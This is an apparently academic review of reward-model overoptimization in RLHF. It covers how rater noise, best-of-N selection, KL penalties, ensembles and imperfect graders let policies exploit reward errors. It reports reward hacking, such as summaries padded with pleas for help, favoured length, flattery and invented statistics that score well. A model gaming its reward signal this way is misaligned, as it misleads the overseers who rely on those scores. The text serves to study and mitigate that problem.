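Both results suggest why capability alone doesn't determine whether a model copies its supervisor's errors. A more capable model is more likely to represent the correct answer, but it can also detect finer patterns in its supervisor's mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends on the task and the length of training, which fits the mixed results across language questions, chess and reward modelling.

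Researchers have not yet found a method that works reliably across tasks. In 2026 Anthropic still described weak-to-strong supervision as an open problem, and used it to test teams of Claude-based agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

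## Does harder optimization make the errors worse?

A developer can optimize harder by drawing more outputs in best-of-N or by weakening the KL penalty. Both favour the outputs with the highest scores. Some of those outputs are very good, and others score highly because the reward model overrates them.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

In the simple case described earlier, quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer scores 1.46 on average with N = 4 and 3.55 with N = 100. The reward model's scores are right on average across the policy's answers, but it overrates the chosen answer, and does so more as N grows.

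Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal distributions:

real gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If better data reduced the variance of the errors to a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of the gain would be real.

Harder optimization never lowers quality in this simple case, but it can if a few bad answers get very high scores. Suppose 199 in every 200 answers have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining answer is worthless, but the model gives it a score of 2.

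| N | Chance that the worthless kind wins | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.78 |
| 14 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.71 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

This reward model would do very well on a test of ordinary answers, but picking the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) improves quality only up to N = 14 and then ruins it. Optimizing for its scores can also make flattery more common when a few flattering answers score very highly. For some distributions of error, researchers have proved that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the damage.

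### How random flips become a fixed error

Random rater errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a reward model learns from a limited number. For example, a phrase such as "in short" might make no difference to quality and appear in nine comparisons, each time in only one of two otherwise equal answers. Raters would then be choosing at random, and the answers with the phrase would win at least seven of the nine comparisons about 9% of the time. Among a thousand such phrases, about 90 would win that often by chance.

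If answers with a certain phrase won seven comparisons and lost two, a reward model that matched this record would add 1.25 to the score of every answer with that phrase. Even if the labels were random, the resulting error is the same every time the phrase appears, so the policy can raise its score by using it. A second set of random labels would have led the reward model to overrate different phrases. With 900 comparisons for each phrase instead of nine, a record as lopsided as seven to two would almost never occur by chance.

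Random errors can therefore become exploitable errors. More data reduces the problem, and harder optimization makes what remains more harmful.

### Human approval as the KL penalty weakens

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked human raters to compare the policies' summaries with ones that people had written. As the penalty weakened, the raters' approval first rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

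The paper includes summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats from where it started. One, of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Other summaries repeat the same misspelled word and end with a plea for help. The summaries still convey the gist of the posts.

Raters disliked these summaries, so the policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer. A test of a later, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model suggests where the pleas for help may have come from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time. It had probably learned from other forums that good summaries often end with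 a question. A larger reward model scored the original higher 75% of the time.

The larger reward model still favoured length more than the raters did. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, raters chose the improved version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

A more accurate measure can be optimized further before the results get worse. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, to optimize ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Approval peaked after less optimization, and at a much lower level, than with the reward models.

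As in the InstructGPT study, raters judged the results, so the experiment could not reveal errors that they shared.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Measuring such curves precisely with human judgments is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the gold-reward design described earlier. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. The smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of its labels. The label always favoured the output with the higher gold reward, so no labels were flipped, and any loss of quality had to come from the smaller models' imperfect fit.

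The researchers measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas described the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement runs out. Their values differ between the two methods. In the first formula, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats.

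Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result, which is stronger evidence for it than a fit to the data they already had.

They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the training comparisons, a reward model may keep favoring longer answers well after the extra words have stopped helping. Optimization also selects outputs that the reward model overrates by chance, but they see this mainly as a reason why quality rises more slowly than the score from the start.

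Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones did not. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass, whereas 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it.

A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its reward model score and its gold reward was about the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. This is evidence against one prediction of the magnifying view, that larger policies should overoptimize sooner because more capable models find a reward model's weaknesses more easily. But the evidence comes from only two sizes of model, both weak by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may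 not hold for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so a developer can't infer much about a safe KL limit for one method from the limit for the other.

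Their formula also gives an estimate of the value of fresh labels. If the developer divides the same total distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gain rises by

β × d × log k

Four rounds would add 1.4 × β × d. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

The effect on a single question can be irregular. In one of their examples, a small reward model chose the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

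| N | Chosen answer | Score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, a sponge, wins at N = 10 but loses to worse answers at larger N. The gold reward model also errs by giving the pothole a higher reward than the sponge, so an experiment of this kind counts the pothole as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people actually want.

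### When the labels vary

Gao and colleagues used labels without flips, so they could not measure what rater errors add. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found an answer incidentally in *AlpacaFarm*, while building cheap simulated raters out of language models. Their best single simulated rater, a GPT-4 prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But policies trained on its labels kept improving, as judged by that same rater, however hard the researchers optimized, while policies trained on human labels improved and then got worse.

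The researchers suspected that the single rater was too consistent. They built a pool of 13 simulated raters from three language models and reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random. They measured variability by how often a label differed from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Labels that differ from the majority | Does quality eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes |
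| One GPT-4 rater | 10% | No |
| One GPT-4 rater, with flips | not reported | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters | 26% | No |
| 13 simulated raters, with flips | 43% | Yes |

The random flips caused most of the decline in quality, and the decline was greatest when they were combined with the 13 simulated raters. Differences among the raters alone did not make quality fall. In best-of-N tests at flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, quality first declined at 25%, and the decline was generally worse at higher rates.

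Gao and colleagues found a decline without any flips, so flips can't be the only cause. But they optimized harder and often used much smaller reward models. The most likely explanation is that flips make quality peak sooner. In the earlier example, one answer in 200 was worthless but overrated. If such answers were four times as common, the best N would fall from 14 to 7 and the peak quality from 0.87 to 0.76.

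Human judgments of the trained policies show what the noise cost. The comparison was with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Policy | How often people preferred it to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 44% |
| Trained on noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| Trained on the consistent GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Trained on human labels | 55% |

The noisy simulated labels brought no benefit, but the human labels, which also varied a lot, produced the best policy. Noise did not prevent improvement as long as the researchers stopped training in time. Reinforcement learning usually did best after 40 to 80 of the planned 390 steps.

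The human labels also had an advantage in this test, because people with similar tastes judged the result. Raters chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Training on their labels raised the average length of answers from 278 characters to 683. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the policies had become more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the base policy credited the German people, while the policy trained on human labels gave a detailed history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

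### Several reward models instead of one

If random label errors make each reward model overrate different outputs, a developer can train several models and distrust scores that differ between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used up to 46,000 comparisons, with no errors in some sets and 25% of the labels reversed in others. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences.

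Each ensemble had five reward models. All five learned from the same labels and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the part that produces the score. The researchers combined the scores in three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five.
- The mean minus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models score one answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.5, because one model greatly overrates it. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 0.9, and the higher penalized mean, 1.5 to about 1.0 with λ = 0.5.

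When the labels contained errors, best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500 overoptimized single reward models. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or the ensemble's penalized mean, prevented this, but using the plain mean did not. All three methods raised the final gold reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Those percentages make the benefit look larger than it was. Gold rewards have no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts. In direct comparisons under noisy labels, using reward models with 44 million parameters, the ensembles' answers had a higher gold reward than single reward models' answers about 58% of the time. The plain mean did almost as well as the two cautious methods. With 1.3 billion parameters, the plain mean won 72% of the time and the penalized mean 74%.

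In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. A KL penalty limits every change to the policy, whereas the ensemble mainly limits changes whose value is uncertain.

The disagreement among the five models supports this explanation. Noisy labels made them disagree much more from the start. During reinforcement learning, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the penalized mean. The policy that maximized the mean moved towards outputs that some of the models overrated.

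An ordinary accuracy test would not have identified the vulnerable reward models. Among the five trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

Ensembles offer little protection against errors that every member learns. Coste and colleagues asked their policies for the nearest airport to Seattle. The policy trained against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained against the two cautious ensembles gave more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles to the south. If raters rarely check such details, all five reward models will give a confident false answer a high score, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

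### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

A developer who knows that quality will peak still has to decide when to stop optimizing. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the amount of data. Their model has a large stock of possible answers, each with a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a share p of these answers is relevant. The policy then picks one using the information from M comparisons.

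The amount of data sets the first limit on how much the policy can improve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt, that leaves about 2pM. The data don't distinguish any other answer from the average, so the policy can at best find the best of these. On average, the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

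The second limit comes from the KL budget, K, which is the divergence that the developer allows. A policy that stays within K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Together, these give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons determines the limit. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons lets a policy come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when both quantities are large.

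Improvement is therefore slow whether the KL budget or the number of comparisons increases. Doubling the gain takes four times the KL budget. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit imposed by the data by only 37%.

### Why random errors leave the form unchanged

The limit holds whether or not the labels contain errors, because noisy labels can't reveal more than perfect ones. Showing that a policy can still get close to the limit with noisy labels is harder. Aouad and colleagues do this by taking about √(2M) answers, where M is the number of comparisons, comparing every pair once, and ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win. With 100,000 comparisons, that is 447 answers, each compared with the 446 others. A single wrong label changes an answer's share of wins by only 1/446, so the errors largely cancel.

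If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the top answer in this ranking is almost as good as the best one, and the difference shrinks to zero as M grows. Noise therefore leaves the form of the law the same but lowers the constant in front of the square root, and this loss disappears with enough comparisons.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They gave each smaller model 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N achieved at any N. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the results for reward models with 0.6 billion parameters (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

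| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 33.6% flipped | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. For larger reward models trained on clean labels, √(log M) fits better by a statistically significant margin. The law held roughly even though the gold rewards of real answers were not normally distributed.

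### What the law implies about when to stop

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). With a smaller budget, the developer gives up improvement that the data could support. Optimizing beyond the advised budget can bring no further benefit and may do harm.

Nobody knows p, which stands for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. With 100,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 11.5 nats if p is 1, but only 4.6 nats if p is one in a thousand. In best-of-N, the first value would allow an N of more than 250,000 and the second about 270. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding how much to raise a working budget when new data arrive than for choosing the initial budget.

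The theory also describes only how much a policy can gain. In the proof, the reward model scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so an answer with little evidence gets a score close to the average. Optimizing this score harder never lowers expected quality. Real reward models don't adjust for limited evidence this way by default, but penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of them is a rough way to add the adjustment.

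Above all, the result for noisy labels assumes that the errors are independent and unbiased, so each label depends only on the true qualities of the two answers and on chance. If raters overrate confident answers, an answer's win rate reflects its quality plus a bonus for confidence, however many comparisons the developer collects. If the bonus is unrelated to quality, normally distributed and as variable as quality itself, the policy still achieves 71% of the gain. But if raters greatly overrate a few bad answers, as in the example with one worthless answer in 200, additional comparisons only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. A developer who followed the rule and raised the KL budget as data accumulated would push the policy further past its peak.

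## What can be proved about how far small errors spread

The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues depends on its assumptions about rater errors, and theorems that start from other assumptions reach very different conclusions. Some show that the effect of rater errors vanishes with enough comparisons, while others show that two wrong scores among a thousand can eliminate almost all of a policy's potential gain.

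### Accurate scores and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the standard way of fitting a reward model. They assume that an output's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Raters then make mistakes, but not consistent ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted scores satisfy

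typical error in a score gap ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C depends on how large the scores can get. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit, so the fitted reward converges to the true one.

The "typical error" is an average over the pairs that raters compared. A policy can produce other outputs, and their scores may be badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four outputs, presented here as four answers to a question.

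| Answer | True reward |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0 |
| With a summary | 0.1 |
| With an invented statistic | −1 |
| With an invented statistic and a summary | −0.9 |

Nearly all the comparisons are between the last two answers, so they show only whether a summary helps. In only one comparison, a rater sees the plain answer next to the one with an invented statistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater has a 27% chance of choosing the invented statistic. If that happens, the reward model learns to score invented statistics highly, and a policy that maximizes its score will produce one. The policy then earns at least one point less than it could have. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1, however many comparisons between the last two answers the developer collects.

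The case is extreme because the informative comparison remains the only one of its kind as the data grow. If 1% of comparisons were like it, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 of them, and the mistake would almost certainly disappear. But text has many features, and raters will see some only a few times. The earlier example had the same problem, with phrases that won seven of nine comparisons by luck.

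### Pessimism about rarely compared outputs

Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons determine the scores of the outputs that a policy might produce. Where coverage is poor, Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means judging a policy by the lowest value that is consistent with the data:

pessimistic score = fitted score − margin of uncertainty

In the example, the effect of an invented statistic is still very uncertain after a single comparison, so both answers with such a statistic get a large deduction. The policy chooses one of the other two answers and loses at most 0.1. With more comparisons, the small benefit of a summary becomes clear and the loss goes to zero.

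In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage factor

The coverage factor is close to 1 in the example, but it grows if raters have rarely compared outputs like those the best policy would produce. The comparisons don't have to cover bad outputs, because the policy avoids outputs whose quality is uncertain. If the comparisons don't cover the best policy's outputs, the same guarantee still holds relative to any policy whose outputs they do cover. The bound for robust DPO has a similar form and also requires coverage.

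Developers can't compute the margin of uncertainty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute, and the ensemble penalty described earlier is another. Developers can also ask raters to compare the pairs about which the data are least informative. In the example, that means collecting more comparisons between answers with and without the invented statistic.

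However, if the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, the researchers' bound includes an error that doesn't shrink to zero with more data. They left open whether a better proof could remove it. Pessimism also can't correct for raters who consistently favor answers with invented statistics, because more comparisons would narrow the margin around the wrong value.

### Flip rates close to one half

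*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies how many flipped labels DPO and related methods can tolerate. In its setting, each prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the right one depends on which of two groups the prompt belongs to. The network represents prompts as points on a sphere, where the groups form two clusters. Labels flip at random with probability e, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as is usual in practice.

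If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model prefers the wrong answer on at most this share of new prompts:

c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is 0.00004 for γ = 1/2. For γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, which guarantees very little.

The flip rate does not appear in the formula, so the same limit applies at any flip rate up to a little below one half. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), so going from 200 labels to 20,000 reduces it by a factor of about seven. When the clusters are looser, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor that applies to reward models and robust DPO.

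Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular attitudes. Statements about removing safety precautions formed clusters whose centres were 5.1 units apart. For statements about "acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate), the distance was 18.3, and the model stayed accurate at higher flip rates. A version trained to follow instructions separated both sets more widely and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model did worse on both measures. The harm from random errors therefore depends partly on how well the model already distinguishes the cases.

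The theorem applies to choosing between two known answers to prompts like those in the training data, not to a policy that searches for new outputs with high scores. It also assumes that labels flip at random, but someone who corrupts labels deliberately can choose the ones that do the most harm.

### Two wrong scores in a thousand

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that moves between states and sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In some states, the reward it sees differs from the true reward.

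If the errors can take any form, the agent can't learn what to do. Every set of true rewards has a mirror image, in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1. Some pattern of errors makes the two look the same to the agent, so it behaves the same way in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) extends the result to learning from human behaviour, showing that without any assumption about how people err, every behaviour is compatible with every set of preferences.

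Limiting the number of errors does not by itself keep the loss small. Suppose that ten states have true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and that the agent can reach any of them and stay there. If two errors swap the apparent rewards of the best and worst states, the agent settles in the worst state and earns 0.1 per step instead of 1. With n states whose rewards are evenly spaced from 1/n to 1, the same two errors cause a loss of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.999 for a thousand states. An agent that picked one of the thousand states at random would earn about 0.5 per step on average.

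Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can lose just as much even if it accounts for the risk, by treating the rewards it sees only as evidence and maximizing the expected true reward. This is because it can't tell which two states have the wrong rewards.

The theorem assumes the errors occur where they do the most harm. If two of a thousand states instead had random observed rewards, the state that looked best would be one of those two only about 0.2% of the time. Exploitable rater errors are closer to the worst case, because optimization selects for them.

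The agent can recover the true rewards if it can observe each state from more than 2q places and at most q of them give false readings, because the majority is then always right. In the robot hand example, three cameras would be enough if the hand could block only one at a time. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors but less suitable for human misjudgments. Three raters who share a misconception would all make the same error, so taking the majority would not correct it.

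### A slightly wrong model of the rater

A developer who infers a reward from people's choices has to assume a model of how people choose, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which is only approximately right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a small mistake in such a model can affect the inferred reward, in a setting where people demonstrate a task instead of comparing outputs.

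Hong and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the inferred reward is almost completely wrong. Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and the learner assumes that they tend to pick numbers they consider good. One person prefers low numbers but is oddly drawn to numbers extremely close to 1. If the learner sees this person pick 1, it concludes that the person prefers high numbers. The narrower the range of this attraction, the closer the person's behaviour is to the assumed model, but the less likely the person is to pick from that range, so the learner would rarely see such misleading data. Hong and colleagues therefore think the case is unlikely to arise in practice.

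They also give a condition under which the damage stays in proportion. Roughly, as the reward changes, each action may become more likely and then less likely, but not more likely again. (The exact condition, strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount c.) Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

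With c = 2, a divergence of 0.1 nats limits the squared error to 0.1, and halving the divergence halves the limit.

Many simulated biases satisfy the condition, but ordinary misclicks do not. If a rater misclicks on 20% of comparisons, the chance of choosing the worse output levels off at 20% as the gap between the scores grows, and a curve that levels off doesn't keep curving downward. The flip formula shows that misclicks still do limited harm, so inference can be stable even where this theorem doesn't apply.

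Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from their play. Its estimate improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate. This is encouraging, but the location of a landing pad is a single number, and preferences about text are much more complicated.

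### When an extreme score costs almost nothing

A KL penalty should discourage a policy from exploiting a very rare output with an absurdly high score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how quickly extreme errors become rarer. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a normally distributed error.

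Suppose a trained policy produces outputs that score above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average score then rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t², and a light tail, where that probability is exp(−t).

| t | Outputs above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
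|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same increase in score with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer outputs with more extreme scores. If those scores are errors, true quality doesn't improve, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed reward, however large the increase in score and however small the KL divergence.

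By contrast, if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. In the earlier example of rare, overrated answers, no error was larger than 2, yet hard optimization ruined quality because only worthless answers had errors.

The heavy-tailed result shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. A developer can also rule out this particular failure by capping the reward.

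### Raters who care to different degrees

Training can also go wrong when no rater makes a mistake, if some care much more about the outcome than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained policy

in the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. Each rater assigns every output a value between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(s × (value of A − value of B)). The number s sets how decisively raters choose. At s = 5, a rater who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time.

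For example, suppose that 19% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The average value is 0.19 for A and 0.081 for B. Yet B wins 50.5% of comparisons, and a policy that always produces B provides only 43% of the benefit of one that always produces A. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its choices are only four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 12). The same would happen if the 19% had noticed a serious fault in B that the others missed.

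If every rater very slightly preferred B, B would also win 50.5% of comparisons. With one comparison per rater, no method can distinguish the two populations. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method therefore has a distortion of at least about s/2, or 2.5 at s = 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It looks for a policy that no rival within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons.

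RLHF and DPO can do worse. Their distortion is at least about s without a KL limit and can grow exponentially with s with one. It can be arbitrarily large if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently. These are worst cases. When all raters have the same values, RLHF can recover those values without loss from enough comparisons.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

Apart from differences in how much raters care, the theorems reach different conclusions mainly because of three assumptions.

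| Assumption | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater errors are independent of what the outputs contain | Enough comparisons remove their effect, even at flip rates near one half | Two wrong scores can cost almost everything |
| The comparisons cover the outputs of a good policy | A pessimistic policy does nearly as well as that policy | A single unlucky label can decide what the policy does |
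| Errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality | Harder optimization keeps improving true quality | With heavy tails, a policy can get a very high score with almost no KL divergence and no real gain |

Kwa and colleagues checked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that it scored very highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the scores are light-tailed, but that doesn't prove that the error in them is, and 16,000 texts are too few to show much about outputs that occur once in a million.

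The evidence on coverage is less direct. Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated data, but they cite the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed as a real case of the failure they describe. This fits Gao and colleagues' own explanation. Im and Li checked the geometry that their theorem assumes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the points representing the statements lay at nearly the same distance from the origin, with a standard deviation below 1%, and in nearly the same direction as their group's average.

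The assumption of independence has the weakest support. The majority-of-three test suggested that raters' disagreements about summaries were close to independent, but it could not detect mistakes the raters shared. Kwa and colleagues write that independence between error and quality "seems to be violated in practice". The favourable theorems don't apply where raters prefer an answer because it is longer or agrees with a mistaken user.

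## What training on imperfect automatic graders shows

It is hard to test whether human raters' errors are independent or exploitable, because nobody knows exactly which of their judgments are wrong. An automatic grader is a program or model that scores outputs in place of a person. Researchers can start with one that is always right, add errors of their choosing, and measure what the policy learns.

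Automatic graders also supply much of the reward in current training. In the standard method, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Most open reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, now depend on this method, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors by such graders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the method also became central to OpenAI's o1.

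Programs have replaced human raters mainly where an answer can be checked automatically. In medicine, science and open-ended writing, developers increasingly use language models as judges, often with a list of criteria called a rubric. People still write many of the answer keys and tests, so their mistakes can enter the reward even when a program grades the answers.

### The signal factor J

A grader that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

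average reward for a correct answer = 1 − FN

average reward for a wrong answer = FP

The difference is the signal factor:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones. When the grader flips every verdict with the same probability e, both error rates equal e and J = 1 − 2e. Random flips in human comparisons shrink the better output's lead by the same factor, 1 − 2e.

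J can be low even when accuracy is high. If a model gets only 5% of its questions right, a grader that rejects every answer is 95% accurate, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it.

The review reports error rates for two real graders on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.50.

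### Predictions above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random grading errors do to a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. In the simplest case, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

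−η × J × [p(1 − p)]² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. Above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear. At zero, there is no systematic change, and below zero, wrong answers take over.

According to this theory, as long as J is above the threshold, noise affects only the speed of learning. At a J of 0.5, a model that is right half the time learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect grader, if the two error rates are equal. The slowdown is worse near the end of training. With a perfect grader, the remaining error rate falls in proportion to the inverse square of training time, so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as long. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the same reduction takes ten times as long. A developer who stops at a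 fixed time may therefore stop before the model reaches the accuracy that the theory predicts.

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They randomly altered the test programs' verdicts and averaged five runs for each setting.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
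| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

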